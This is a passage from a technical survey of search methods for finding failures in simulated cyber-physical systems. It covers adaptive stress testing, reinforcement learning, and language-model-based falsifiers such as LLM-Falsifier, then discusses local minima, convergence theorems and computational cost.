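where *Q* is the seed's average total reward from that point on, *N* is the number of visits to the point and *n* is the number of times the search has picked that seed there. Lee and colleagues set *c* to 100. After 100 visits, a seed with an average of −300 over 60 tries rates −272, while one with an average of −340 over four tries rates −233. The search picks the second, since four tries say little about how good it is. To stop the tree from spreading too thinly, another rule limits how many seeds it may try at each point, to about 25 after 100 visits.

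Consecutive seeds, such as 1,000 and 1,001, can produce very different disturbances, so the search cannot make small adjustments to a promising disturbance, as CMA-ES could. It can only keep a promising start to a run and draw new seeds for the rest.

#### The collision-avoidance study

Lee and colleagues searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft, running 2,000 iterations on each. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The search controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction from the system. It found a failure in 18 of the 100 encounters.

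That figure is not an accident rate, because the researchers chose starting positions that were likely to lead to a near collision. In the other 82 encounters, either no collision was possible or the search missed one, and the results cannot show which.

The details of the failures were more informative than the number of failures. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a simulated pilot took to react to the first instruction, and one pilot then began climbing towards the other aircraft from below. In others, a pilot flew against the instruction during the delay before complying, which pilots do not normally do. The ACAS X developers received these results while they were still working on the system, and a US standards body accepted ACAS X in September 2018.

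The same paper extends the method to compare two systems. Two simulators, one with the new system and one with an older system, run on the same seeds, and the reward favours runs in which only the new system fails. Developers can use this to check whether an update has introduced new faults.

### Reinforcement learning

Tree search keeps separate estimates for each node, so results at one node don't improve the estimates at similar ones. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network as the policy, which can generalise to similar states. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found more probable failures than Monte Carlo tree search, and did so more efficiently.

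*Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applies the idea to temporal-logic requirements of the form "always φ". At fixed intervals, the policy receives the system's current output and a reward, and chooses the next input value. If the run ends without a violation, the search starts another, up to a set number of runs. *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, by Chang, Vargas and colleagues, uses the approach to find manoeuvres that cause other vehicles to crash.

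Robustness makes a poor step-by-step reward. Suppose that in AT1, which limits the car to 120 miles per hour, the car reaches 100, slows to 60 and then speeds up to 90. The smallest margin so far stays at 20 after the first peak, so braking and accelerating earn the same reward. A local measure such as 120 minus the current speed would go from 20 to 60 and then to 30, showing that accelerating moved the car closer to breaking the limit.

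CRLFal, a 2026 tool by Gon, Kundu and Ray, uses a more general reward of this local kind. According to Khandait and colleagues, a program called a causation monitor examines the run so far after each step and measures how much the current behaviour contributes to a violation of the STL requirement. That measurement is the reward for the step.

CRLFal trains two neural networks with a standard algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient. The actor takes the current outputs *y* and returns the next input *u*. The critic estimates *Q*(*y*, *u*), the total future reward after choosing *u*, with later rewards discounted by 1% per step. If a step earns reward *r* and leads to outputs *y*′, training moves the critic's estimate towards

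*r* + 0.99 *Q*(*y*′, *u*′),

where *u*′ is the input the actor would choose next. Training then adjusts the actor to choose inputs that the critic rates more highly, by following the critic's gradient. As with FlexiFal's neural surrogate, this is the gradient of a fitted network, and the system under test supplies no derivatives.

In the 2026 competition, CRLFal had a budget of 100 simulations. The transmission's fixed input format allows a change every five seconds, so there are about ten input choices in a 50-second run and about 1,000 over the whole budget. That is very little data for training two networks, so some of the tool's successes may come from early exploration, before the policy has learned much.

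### ForeSee: a tree of sub-formulas

ForeSee also uses Monte Carlo tree search, but its tree represents the requirement instead of the run. It uses the search to choose which part of the requirement's formula to score with QB-robustness.

AT6abc, for example, joins AT6a and two similar requirements with "and". The tree's root has three branches, one for each requirement, and each splits into an engine-speed part and a road-speed part, giving six leaves. ForeSee chooses a leaf and runs CMA-ES for ten rounds on that leaf's score. The result affects how often ForeSee returns to that branch. A bonus for rarely tried branches, similar to the one in adaptive stress testing, keeps the search from settling too early.

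By default, CMA-ES tries ten inputs per round when each input is a list of ten numbers. At that setting, one trial of a leaf takes 100 simulations, and trying all six leaves once takes 600 of the 1,500 that the competition allows. A requirement with a single predicate, such as AT1, has only one leaf, so ForeSee amounts to CMA-ES.

### Elimelech and colleagues: changing the environment

Choosing disturbances during a run does not help a tester decide where to put the obstacles. An RRT that steers a run with disturbances also works poorly for requirements to complete a task, because it searches for the moment when a safe run turns unsafe, and a run in which a delivery robot never arrives has no such moment.

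Elimelech and colleagues apply motion planning differently, in a method they call meta-planning. Each node in their tree is a complete environment together with the system's run in it. To extend the tree, the search makes a local change to an environment, such as moving one obstacle, and updates the run. The search succeeds when it reaches an environment in which the run violates the requirement, regardless of the sequence of changes that led there.

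Updating a run can take much less computation than simulating a new one. If a car drives for 20 seconds and its sensors first detect the moved obstacle at 12 seconds, the car behaves the same until then. A simulator that can resume mid-run has to repeat only the last eight seconds, or 40% of the run. If the change affects the car from the start, the simulator has to repeat the whole run.

Meta-planning does not need a robustness score, so it suits requirements that are hard to score. It can also handle discrete choices, such as the type of an obstacle, which most numerical optimisers do not support directly. Like any RRT, it works better with a sensible measure of distance, and Lee and colleagues' objection about mixed variables also applies to environments. Elimelech and colleagues say their method can run with no knowledge of the system, and that testers can improve it by gradually adding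 knowledge.

Elimelech and colleagues tested meta-planning on a simulated car whose neural-network controller steers around obstacles, and gave the other search methods the same environment-based inputs. They reported in a May 2026 journal paper that meta-planning performed better than the alternatives. This result is relevant to learned controllers, which are the main reason for black-box testing, but it comes from one type of car and one task. How much the method saves elsewhere depends on how often a change leaves the early part of the run intact.

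### LLM-Falsifier

Large language models already contain a lot of general knowledge about cars, aircraft and controllers. LLM-Falsifier, a method published in September 2026, uses a language model as the optimiser. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* describes its loop:

1. A program extracts the names of the input signals from the Simulink files and the names of the output signals from the requirement.
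2. The language model receives a prompt with the permitted ranges and the ten most recent results, and proposes one new input.
3. The simulator runs the input. Unless the run is a counterexample, the result goes into the next prompt.

The search needs no random inputs to start with, because the language model also proposes the first one. The researchers compared four prompts, each of which contains everything in the one before it:

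| Prompt | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | numbered inputs with their ranges, and the scores of past inputs |
| 2 | the names of the signals, and the requirement in STL |
| 3 | the values of the output signals at the times of the control points |
| 4 | the critical time of each run, and the output values at that time |

The critical time is the moment that determines the score. In AT1 this is when the speed is highest, so for the near miss the prompt includes the fact that the score of 0.419 comes from a speed of 119.6 at 20 seconds.

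Finding the critical time takes more care when a requirement has several temporal operators. One example requires that, for every moment in the first ten seconds, a signal *x* is at least zero at some point between one and three seconds later. In the run shown, the margin is smallest at 2 seconds, when the window runs from 3 to 5 seconds. *x* is highest in that window at 3 seconds, so this is the critical time, because lowering *x* there reduces the score from 0.6 to 0.54.

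#### What each kind of information contributed

To save money, the researchers compared the prompts using gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, with little reasoning. Each run stopped after 100 simulations. Each cell below gives the number of successful runs out of ten and, in brackets, the average number of simulations per success.

| Requirement | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
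| AT1 (speed) | 9 (25.2) | 10 (1.4) | 10 (1.4) | 10 (1.2) |
| AT6b (engine and road speed) | 5 (60.2) | 9 (50.7) | 10 (14.2) | 10 (9.3) |
| AT54 (fourth gear) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CC5 (chain of cars) | 10 (12.0) | 5 (59.0) | 4 (49.5) | 7 (29.0) |
| NNx (magnet, three conditions) | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.0) |

On AT1, nearly all the difference came from the names and the requirement. Anyone who knows that the inputs are a throttle and a brake, and that the car has to exceed 120, will try full throttle without braking. A record of an open model's reasoning shows the same inference: "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed." ATheNA's engineers had to write this kind of knowledge into their scores by hand.

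AT6b is harder to guess because the car must exceed 50 miles per hour within eight seconds while the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute. Names alone helped only a little. The output signals, which show how far each speed was from its limit, cut the average from about 51 simulations to 14.

Extra information can also hurt performance. On CC5, a requirement about the gaps in a chain of five cars, the language model succeeded in every run when given only scores, but in only half the runs when also given the names and the requirement. The extra information may have led it to a plausible strategy that did not work, much as ATheNA's hand-written function led its search away from the failures on AT6a.

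On NNx, the language model found a counterexample at the first attempt in every run, even with a prompt that contained only numbered ranges. Random sampling had found none in 15,000 simulations. The meaning of the input names cannot explain this success, because that prompt had no names. Perhaps the model tends to propose regular inputs, such as the same value at every control point, which random sampling almost never produces.

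#### Comparison with other tools

For the main comparison, the researchers used all four kinds of information and gpt-5-mini, a larger model, with a lot of reasoning. They ranked tools by the number of successful runs and then by the average number of simulations. Against the 2025 competition results, LLM-Falsifier ranked first on 14 of 21 requirements, including two ties. On six requirements, the first simulation in each of the ten runs was a counterexample.

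Simple rules such as testing corners can also succeed at the first attempt, so the paper overstates the difficulty when it calls such successes nearly impossible for a purely numerical method, which has no information before its first simulation. The language model's advantage is that it can often use the names to choose which corner to try.

It failed in every run on four requirements: AT51, AT54, the steam condenser and the magnet with the looser tolerance. On the magnet with the tighter tolerance, it succeeded in one run out of ten, while random sampling always succeeded. The magnet's input is named as a reference position, which gives little indication of which sequence of positions will cause a failure. On AT51 and AT54, the scores form plateaus, and knowing that the inputs are a throttle and a brake is not enough to predict when the gearbox will shift.

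LLM-Falsifier stopped after 100 simulations, while the other tools could use 1,500, so its success rate might rise with a larger budget. However, FReaK needed fewer than ten simulations on average for AT51 and AT54, and about 45 for the steam condenser, so 100 simulations were enough for a method suited to these requirements.

The choice of language model also mattered. On CCx, another requirement for the chain of cars, gpt-5-mini succeeded in all ten runs, gpt-5-nano in one and gpt-oss-20b, an open model, in none. All three falsified AT1 in every run, with barely more than one simulation on average.

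### GLLMPro

GLLMPro, which entered the competition in 2026, works similarly but requests up to eight inputs at a time. Its prompt contains the requirement, the original signal names and the scores of earlier inputs. According to Khandait and colleagues, it used GPT-5 with little reasoning and a budget of 1,500 simulations per run. Before each simulation, a program checks the proposed input and discards it if it is malformed, falls outside the input limits or repeats an earlier test.

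The language model also outputs a short reason for each proposal and lists the earlier tests that the proposal builds on. After a run, a tester can use these links to check whether the search mostly refined good inputs or kept trying new regions. The model generates the links itself, so they may not match how it produced the proposals.

### Which methods are strictly zero-order

None of these methods uses derivatives of the system under test, but most of them use more than one score per simulation.

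| Method | What the search uses | Strictly zero-order? |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stress testing with seeds | probability, failure flag and miss distance at each step | no |
| CRLFal | outputs and a reward at each step | no |
| ForeSee | one score per simulation, for a part of the requirement it selects | yes |
| Meta-planning | environments, complete runs and partial simulations | no |
| LLM-Falsifier, prompt 1 | past inputs and scores | yes |
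| LLM-Falsifier, prompt 2 | past inputs and scores, names and the requirement | scores only from the system, plus outside knowledge |
| LLM-Falsifier, prompts 3 and 4 | the same, plus output signals | no |
| GLLMPro | past inputs and scores, names and the requirement | scores only from the system, plus outside knowledge |

If LLM-Falsifier with prompt 4 needs fewer simulations than CMA-ES, this may be because it has more information rather than because it uses scores better. With prompt 1, where the information is most nearly equal, gpt-5-nano still did well on several requirements, though its training still gave it tendencies that a numerical optimiser lacks.

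### Benchmarks in the training data

The competition's benchmarks have been public for years. Khandait and colleagues link to an open repository with the benchmark models and validation results, and reports on earlier competitions go back to 2017. The GPT-5 models' training data could therefore have included the transmission model, its requirements and descriptions of inputs that violate them. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* does not discuss this possibility.

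The comparison of prompts does not show whether the improvement from 25.2 simulations to 1.4 came from general knowledge about cars, from memory of the benchmark or from both. Adding the names and the requirement explains what the inputs mean, but it can also identify the benchmark. A throttle from 0 to 100, a brake from 0 to 325 and a limit of 120 for 20 seconds could be enough to recognise AT1.

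General knowledge is enough to explain the result on AT1, since the answer is obvious to anyone who has driven a car. The failures to falsify AT51 and AT54 also count against recall, because other tools had falsified both many times. This evidence is weak, since a published counterexample may use a different input format, and a model could retain the fact that a requirement is falsifiable but not how to falsify it.

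A better test would keep the familiar names but change the system, so that remembered inputs no longer work. For example, a tester could alter the gear ratios and limits of the transmission, or use a company's unpublished controller. The 2026 competition includes automatically generated systems, and a tester could generate new ones after a language model's training had ended. But their signals have names like *b*₁ and *b*₂, so they would test how well the model searches with numbers, not whether it can apply what it knows about machines.

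## When and why the search escapes local minima

Corso and colleagues say that a black box rules out gradients and that testers should prefer optimisers that can escape local minima, because the score usually has many. This advice implies that some zero-order methods can't escape, although engineers often justify zero-order search by saying that it avoids the local minima in which gradient descent gets stuck. A score with a single input is enough to check which methods can escape.

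### A score with two wells

Let the input *x* lie between 0 and 10, with the score

*f*(*x*) = min(0.5 + 0.3|*x* − 4|, 5|*x* − 9.5| − 0.5).

The score forms a wide, shallow well from 0 to 9. Its minimum is 0.5, at 4, so this well contains no counterexamples. A narrow, steep well runs from 9 to 10, with a minimum of −0.5 at 9.5. The score is negative between 9.4 and 9.6, so 2% of inputs are counterexamples. The two wells meet at 9, in a ridge with a score of 2.

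Gradient descent repeatedly moves the input a short distance downhill, say 0.05. From 7, the search reaches 4 after 60 moves to the left and stays there, because every short move from 4 raises the score. From 9.2, it moves right and finds a counterexample at 9.45 on the fifth move. Every start below 9 leads to 4 and every start above 9 leads into the narrow well, so one random start in ten succeeds.

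Nelder-Mead has the same trouble, although it uses no gradient. With one input, it keeps two points, say 6 and 7. It reflects the worse point, 7, through 6 to reach 5. This is an improvement, so it tries twice as far and reaches 4. The pair is now 4 and 6. The reflection of 6 is 2, which scores no better than 6, so the method tries a point closer to 4. From then on, the gap between the two points halves in each iteration, and the search closes in on 4.

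Uniform random sampling doesn't get stuck, because no draw depends on an earlier one. With 150 samples it finds a counterexample with probability 1 − 0.98^150, or about 95%. Restarting gradient descent from 20 random inputs succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Nelder-Mead would do about as well with 20 restarts if each began with two points close together. These percentages are not for equal numbers of simulations, since each restart takes many. With moves of 0.05, a descent into the wide well takes about 46 moves on average, so 20 such descents would use about 900 simulations.

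A long move can also cross the ridge by chance. If Nelder-Mead starts with the points 0 and 4.75, it reflects 0 through 4.75 and finds a counterexample at 9.5 on the third simulation. Gradient descent can do the same. At 1.1 the slope is −0.3, so a step size of 28 moves the input by 8.4, also to 9.5.

### Uphill moves and wide populations

Simulated annealing can climb out of the wide well. Moving from 4 to 5 raises the score by 0.3, so annealing accepts the move with probability exp(−0.3/*T*), which is about 5% at a temperature of 0.1 and 74% at a temperature of 1. To reach the ridge, the search has to climb 1.5 in total. The probability that it accepts every uphill step is exp(−1.5/*T*), however the climb is divided, because multiplying the exponentials adds the heights of the steps.

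| Temperature | Accepts a rise of 0.3 | Accepts every step of the climb | Long-run share of time at counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 1 in 3.3 million | 99% |
| 0.3 | 37% | 0.7% | 51% |
| 1 | 74% | 22% | 7% |

The last column is for a search that runs forever at one temperature and doesn't stop at a counterexample. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis (1992), in *Simulated Annealing*, explain that such a search eventually visits each input in proportion to exp(−*f*(*x*)/*T*), if it is as likely to propose any move as the reverse move. At a temperature of 0.1, it would eventually spend nearly all its time in the region with the lowest scores, but it might need millions of attempts to get there. At a temperature of 1, it crosses the ridge into that region easily but later wanders out again. Leaving does no harm in falsification, because the search stops at its first negative score.

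The length of the proposed moves can matter more than the temperature. With one input, hit-and-run can propose any point in the input's range. If it draws uniformly, each proposal has a 2% chance of being a counterexample, and annealing always accepts a counterexample because its score is lower. The search would then escape the wide well even if it never accepted an uphill move.

Whether a population method escapes a local minimum depends on how widely it samples. If a normal distribution centred on 4 has a standard deviation of 3, about one draw in 200 is a counterexample. With a standard deviation of 1, it is one in 44 million. The cross-entropy method and CMA-ES can therefore miss the narrow well if their distributions shrink around 4 too soon. Corso and colleagues call CMA-ES effective for global optimisation. *Rethinking Optimization with Differentiable Simulation from a Global Perspective*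 (Antonova, Yang and colleagues, 2022) calls it "technically not fully global" because deeper local minima can trap it. Which description fits the two-well score depends on the starting width.

### Gradient methods can do the same

All these ways of escaping also work with gradients. *Simulated Annealing Type Algorithms for Multivariate Optimization* analyses gradient descent with added noise, which in its simplest form updates the input by

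*x* ← *x* − *a*ₖ∇*f*(*x*) + *b*ₖ*w*ₖ.

Here *w*ₖ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution, and *a*ₖ and *b*ₖ are positive numbers that shrink towards zero. Early in the search the noise is large enough to push the input over ridges. Under suitable conditions, the probability that the search is close to a global minimum tends to 1. *Local Descent for Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yaghoubi and Fainekos, 2018) instead combines gradient descent on robustness with simulated annealing.

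A black-box tester cannot use the slope of the robustness score because the simulator does not return it. Some work on falsification makes the stronger claim that gradient methods cannot minimise robustness at all. *D4+* (2025), for example, argues that no gradient is available because robustness is neither convex nor smooth. The two-well score is neither convex nor smooth, yet it has a slope everywhere except at 4, 9 and 9.5.

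Unlike uphill moves, restarts discard partial progress. If a system has two inputs and its score is the sum of a two-well score for each, the total is exactly zero with one input at 9.5 and the other at 4, so a counterexample needs both inputs in their narrow wells. Only 1% of random starts lead there, so 20 restarts succeed 18% of the time. Annealing can move one input into its narrow well and then work on the other. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis describe a similar case, in which Hajek analysed many identical small problems with a single combined score. At a suitable temperature, the expected time for annealing grew only polynomially with the number of problems, and annealing did better than restarted local search. The experiments they review on standard combinatorial problems had mixed results. For instance, annealing beat repeated local improvement on sparse graph-partitioning problems but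 lost to it on some structured ones.

### What the convergence theorems promise

Solis and Wets (1981), in *Minimization by Random Search Techniques*, proved that random search eventually gets close to the best possible score under two conditions:

- The search never gives up its best input for a worse one, and it adopts any proposal that is better.
- For every region with positive volume, the probability that the search misses the region for ever is zero.

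The theorem does not require the score to be continuous or have a slope, but it excludes failures that occupy no volume in the input space. For example, if the score is *x*² everywhere except at *x* = 1, where it is −10, random sampling will practically never test that one input.

Uniform sampling meets both conditions. A narrowing distribution can break the second, even if every draw could land anywhere. Suppose the chance of hitting the falsifying set is 1% in the first round and halves each round. The chances add up to 2%, so the search has about a 98% chance of never hitting the set. Solis and Wets point out that for any search that samples only near its current input, it is not difficult to construct a score that traps the search.

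Restarted local search also meets both conditions if it draws each starting point uniformly. Solis and Wets report that it always gave them the best results. On six standard test problems with two to six inputs, it used between 135 and 273 function evaluations on average, with no derivatives. They stopped each run when it reached the known minimum. A tester doesn't know the minimum but can stop when the score is negative.

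The theorem describes what happens in the limit. For a finite budget, Solis and Wets show that if every sample has a probability of at least *m* of landing in the target region, then ln β / ln(1 − *m*) samples are enough to reduce the probability of missing it to β. For uniform sampling, *m* is the share of inputs that falsify the requirement.

| Share of inputs that falsify | Success within 1,500 samples | Samples needed for 95% success |
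|---|---|---|
| 2% | almost certain | 149 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 26% | about 15,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.5% | about 300,000 |

The theorem guarantees eventual success in all three rows, but 1,500 simulations are ample in the first and nearly useless in the last. Solis and Wets add that people seldom know a lower bound for *m* in the problems that call for random search.

#### Annealing

Hajek's 1988 paper *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing* gives the exact condition for simulated annealing to converge to the global minima. Let *d*\* be the height the search must be able to climb to reach a global minimum from any local minimum that is not global. In the two-well example, *d*\* is 1.5. If the temperature after *t* iterations is *c*/ln(1 + *t*), the probability that the search is at a global minimum tends to 1 exactly when *c* is at least *d*\*. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis state the result for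 a finite set of inputs, which for a tester would mean a grid.

They explain the condition by counting attempts to escape. An attempt at temperature *T* succeeds with probability roughly exp(−*d*\*/*T*). In the two-well example with *c* = 1.5, this is 1/(1 + *t*). These probabilities sum to infinity over an endless run, so the search always escapes again. With *c* = 1, the probabilities are (1 + *t*)^(−1.5), which sum to only about 1.6, so the search may escape once or twice, or never, before it settles for good.

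A schedule that meets the condition cools very slowly. With *c* = 1.5, the temperature is still 0.2 after 1,500 iterations, and it takes 3.3 million to fall to 0.1. The tester would also have to know *d*\*, which depends on the whole shape of the score. In practice, people cool much faster. Multiplying the temperature by 0.99 each time takes it from 1 to below 0.1 in 230 iterations, which breaks Hajek's condition. Cohn and Fielding (1999), in *Simulated annealing*, say that practitioners consider convergent schedules too slow and usually prefer others. They also give examples in which theory supports a fixed temperature or even fast cooling.

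Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis call this kind of long-run analysis "largely irrelevant" to practice. For very long runs, a plain random walk, which ignores the score, has a better guarantee than annealing. The constants in these guarantees are often larger than the number of possible inputs, so the theory cannot show that annealing is better than testing every input once.

### Dividing up the search space

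Optimistic optimisation avoids getting stuck without any randomness. It splits the search space into regions and always explores the region that could contain the lowest score. For the two-well example, suppose the tester knows that the slope is never steeper than *L*. The method then works as follows:

1. Simulate the midpoint of the whole range.
2. For each interval, compute the lowest score it could contain, which is the midpoint's score minus *L* times half the interval's length.
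3. Split the interval with the lowest result in half, simulate the two new midpoints and return to step 2.

The steepest slope in the example is 5. With *L* = 5, the search divides the range into 16 equal intervals, then splits the one from 9.375 to 10. It finds a counterexample at about 9.53 on its 32nd simulation, and would do so every time.

If the tester wrongly assumes that *L* is 1, the search never finds a counterexample. The midpoint of the interval from 7.5 to 10 scores 1.925, so the search calculates that no input in this interval can score below 0.675. Some interval around 4 always has a lowest possible score below 0.5, so the search keeps splitting intervals in the wide well forever.

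Musavi, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Verification and Parameter Synthesis for Stochastic Systems using Optimistic Optimization*, apply the idea to simulators with random outcomes. Their tool, HooVer, looks for the starting state from which the system is most likely to become unsafe. Because it maximises a probability, it computes an upper bound for each region:

*U* = average result + √(2σ² ln *m* / (*bt*)) + νρ^*h*.

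The square-root term allows for noise. In it, σ measures the noise, *m* is the number of rounds of sampling so far, *b* is the number of simulations in each round, and *t* is the number of rounds spent in the region. The last term allows for better points elsewhere in the region. It shrinks by a factor ρ each time the search splits the region, and *h* is the number of splits.

This approach assumes that the function does not fall too sharply around its maximum, but it does not need a limit on the slope everywhere. *Black-box optimization of noisy functions with unknown smoothness* (Grill, Valko and Munos, 2015) gives 1/ln *x* as an example of a function that breaks a similar assumption. The function approaches its maximum of 0 as *x* approaches 0, but it is still 0.145 below the maximum at *x* = 0.001 and 0.072 below at one millionth. After *h* halvings of the range, the gap shrinks only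 in proportion to 1/*h*, which is slower than νρ^*h* for any ν and any ρ below 1.

The same paper and *Derivative-Free & Order-Robust Optimisation* (2019) both measure difficulty by the near-optimality dimension, which describes how fast the number of promising regions grows as the regions get smaller. The two-well score has a dimension of zero, so this number does not keep growing. Even so, the search had to divide the whole range into 16 intervals before it could rule out the wide well.

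Musavi and colleagues tested HooVer on driving scenarios with up to eight uncertain starting values. HooVer generally came closer to the correct probability with fewer samples than PlasmaLab, an established tool, and had a particular advantage when the probability rose sharply near its maximum. The results depended little on the choice of ν and ρ in those scenarios, but the *L* = 1 example shows that a wrong smoothness assumption can make the search miss a failure completely.

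### No free lunch

Every method that uses past scores makes some assumption about the system. Wolpert and Macready's 1997 no-free-lunch theorem shows that none of these assumptions is best for all systems. If every possible assignment of scores to a finite set of inputs is equally likely, all methods that never repeat a test perform equally well on average.

If a system has three inputs and each either passes or fails, there are eight possible systems. Whatever order a method tests the inputs in, it finds its first failure on the first test in four of these systems, on the second in two, and on the third in one. The remaining system has no failures. Earlier results do not help the method choose the next input, because across these systems whether one input fails is unrelated to whether the others do.

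In real systems, however, nearby inputs tend to have similar scores. A slightly higher throttle, for example, usually gives a slightly higher speed. A method can therefore outperform random search despite the theorem, but only if its assumptions match the system. Hybrid Corner-Random, for instance, does well on benchmarks that fail at extreme inputs.

Smoothness alone does not guarantee that a finite number of tests will find the global minimum either. Solis and Wets cite an argument by Dixon that any finite number of tests leaves an untested region. The function could be changed inside that region to place the global minimum there, while keeping every tested value and remaining twice differentiable. For example, 150 evenly spaced tests of the two-well score would leave gaps of about 0.07, wide enough for a third, even narrower well.

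### Any negative score will do

Falsification is easier than global optimisation in that it doesn't require finding the global minimum. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) points out that a local minimum with a negative score is still a counterexample. The search therefore needs to escape a local minimum only if the score there is zero or higher.

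Suppose the two-well score is a margin in miles per hour and the tester lowers the speed limit by 0.6, which lowers every score by 0.6. The wide well now reaches −0.1, and 11% of inputs are counterexamples instead of 2%. Gradient descent with short moves then finds a counterexample from every starting point, although nine out of ten starts still lead to the wide well and miss the global minimum. An optimiser that is bad at finding the lowest score can therefore still be a good falsifier, especially when the requirement is strict. On a requirement such as AT1, where full throttle breaks the limit by only 0.2 miles per hour, a local minimum is much less likely to be negative.

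### Rugged landscapes in differentiable simulators

Differentiable simulators return both the outcome and its gradient, so they allow a direct comparison between searches with and without gradients. In *Same Physics, Different Gradients*, Shu, Huang and colleagues (2026) review evidence that zero-order methods do better than these simulators' gradients in some circumstances. They stress that even an exact gradient can be of little use to an optimiser that takes steps of finite length.

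Adding 0.01 sin(200*x*) to the two-well score creates a ripple only 0.02 high from trough to peak. The ripple's slope ranges from −2 to 2, while the wide well's slope is only 0.3, so the gradient points the wrong way at about 45% of inputs in the wide well. Gradient descent with very short steps therefore stops in the nearest trough of the ripple. But the scores of two simulations one unit apart on the same side of the well still differ by 0.3, give or take 0.02, so a zero-order method with wide steps can follow the trend despite the ripple.

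The common claim is partly right, because a zero-order method that compares distant points can pass over shallow local minima. Such a method would still end up near 4, at the bottom of the wide well. A gradient method can also pass over these shallow minima by averaging the slope over many nearby inputs.

Averaging slopes does not work if the score jumps. If the score is 1 below *x* = 5 and 0 above it, the slope is zero on both sides, and so is any average of slopes. The average score, however, falls as the sampled inputs move to the right. Such jumps are common when objects collide. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025) identifies two main obstacles to using simulator gradients in robotics: contacts make the gradients wrong, and contact gradients are zero when objects do not touch. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) adds that making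 simulated contact stiffer, and so more realistic, gives the gradient a large variance.

Antonova and colleagues compared search methods with and without gradients on simulated manipulation tasks, giving each method 1,000 optimisation steps. Their gradient methods included descent from random restarts and a hybrid in which Bayesian optimisation picks where to search.

| Task | Score landscape | Result |
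|---|---|---|
| Raising a three-link pole on a cart (400 inputs) | smooth, no contact | all the gradient methods beat CMA-ES and random search by a wide margin |
| Scooping a sugar cube out of syrup (10 inputs) | many shallow local minima | CMA-ES got stuck and failed in most runs, while the hybrid succeeded in most |
| Wrapping a rope around a pole | mostly smooth, with a large plateau | CMA-ES was unreliable, and restarted gradient descent did little better than random search |
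| Steering a pinball | flat areas and jumps | gradients were zero or useless |
| Swinging a cloth, flipping a pancake | rugged | gradients often pointed the opposite way |

The sugar-cube task contradicts the claim that zero-order search avoids local minima, because the zero-order method got stuck and a method with gradients and global exploration did not. The rope task shows that gradient descent can fail even with random restarts. In the last two rows of the table, gradients give little or no help, so a zero-order method loses little or nothing by ignoring them. The goal in all these tasks is the lowest possible score, so the failures do not show that the same methods would miss a counterexample.

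Some of the difficulty comes from how a simulator computes its gradients. *Ostrich* (Kučera and Zimmermann, 2026) presents a simulator that handles hard contacts with large time steps. The paper reports that optimisation converges from random starting points with this simulator's gradients, but is slow with those of one established simulator and stalls with those of another.

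## What the search costs, and how gradient methods compare

Most studies of falsification count simulations, but a tester with a deadline counts hours. The hours also depend on how long each simulation takes, how many can run at once and how long the optimiser takes to choose each input. When simulations run one after another, the total time is

*T* = *N* (*t*_sim + *t*_opt),

where *N* is the number of simulations, *t*_sim is the time for one simulation and *t*_opt is the optimiser's own computing time per simulation.

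If a simulation takes one minute and the optimiser chooses each input instantly, 1,500 simulations take 25 hours. Estimating a falsification rate from ten such searches could take 250 hours, or more than ten days, for a single requirement.

A tester can sometimes shorten the simulation. AT1 concerns only the first 20 seconds of a 50-second drive, so stopping the simulation at 20 seconds gives the same score. If computing time is proportional to simulated time, this cuts the 25 hours to 10.

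### Running simulations in parallel

Extra machines help only if the method can choose several inputs before it has their results. With one-minute simulations, 1,500 of them take the following times:

| Method | 1 machine | 10 machines | 100 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sampling | 25 hours | 2.5 hours | 15 minutes |
| CMA-ES, 10 inputs per round | 25 hours | 2.5 hours | 2.5 hours |
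| Simulated annealing, one search | 25 hours | 25 hours | 25 hours |
| Simulated annealing, ten searches of 150 | 25 hours | 2.5 hours | 2.5 hours |

CMA-ES could use all 100 machines by drawing 100 inputs per round. It would then finish in 15 minutes, but it would update its distribution only 15 times instead of 150. Splitting annealing into ten short searches has a similar drawback, though splitting random sampling does not. If an annealing search typically needs 400 moves to reach a failure, ten searches of 150 moves may all stop too early.

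Rounds also waste some time. If nine simulations take one minute and the tenth takes three, nine machines stand idle for two minutes. Bayesian optimisation, like annealing, normally chooses one input at a time. Variants such as BEACON, which picks 20 inputs per round, can use more machines, but they choose all the inputs in a round before any of that round's results are available.

### The optimiser's own time

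Annealing and CMA-ES take a negligible time to choose an input of ten numbers. A Gaussian process takes longer as the search goes on, because each fit has to solve equations with an *N* × *N* matrix, which takes about *N*³/3 arithmetic operations. Computing the variance at one untested input takes roughly another *N*². On a computer that does ten billion operations per second, the times are about these:

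| Simulations so far | One fit | Rating 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.0001 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| 1,500 | 0.1 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 15,000 | 2 minutes | 4 minutes |

Programs usually repeat the fit many times per iteration to choose the kernel's settings, such as the distance ℓ over which scores stay similar. With 100 fits, an iteration takes about 13 seconds after 1,500 simulations and more than three hours after 15,000. An overhead of 13 seconds is tolerable if each simulation takes a minute, but not if it takes a tenth of a second. If the kernel's settings stay fixed, the program can extend the previous fit in about *N*² operations instead of starting again.

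A language model is slow from the start. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* gives the mean time per iteration on the transmission benchmark as 4.4 seconds for gpt-oss-20b, 10.9 for gpt-5-nano and 81.8 for gpt-5-mini, which had a high reasoning setting. All three falsified AT6b, the requirement on engine and road speed, in every run. Multiplying their average numbers of simulations by these times gives a rough total, and the last column adds ten minutes to each simulation:

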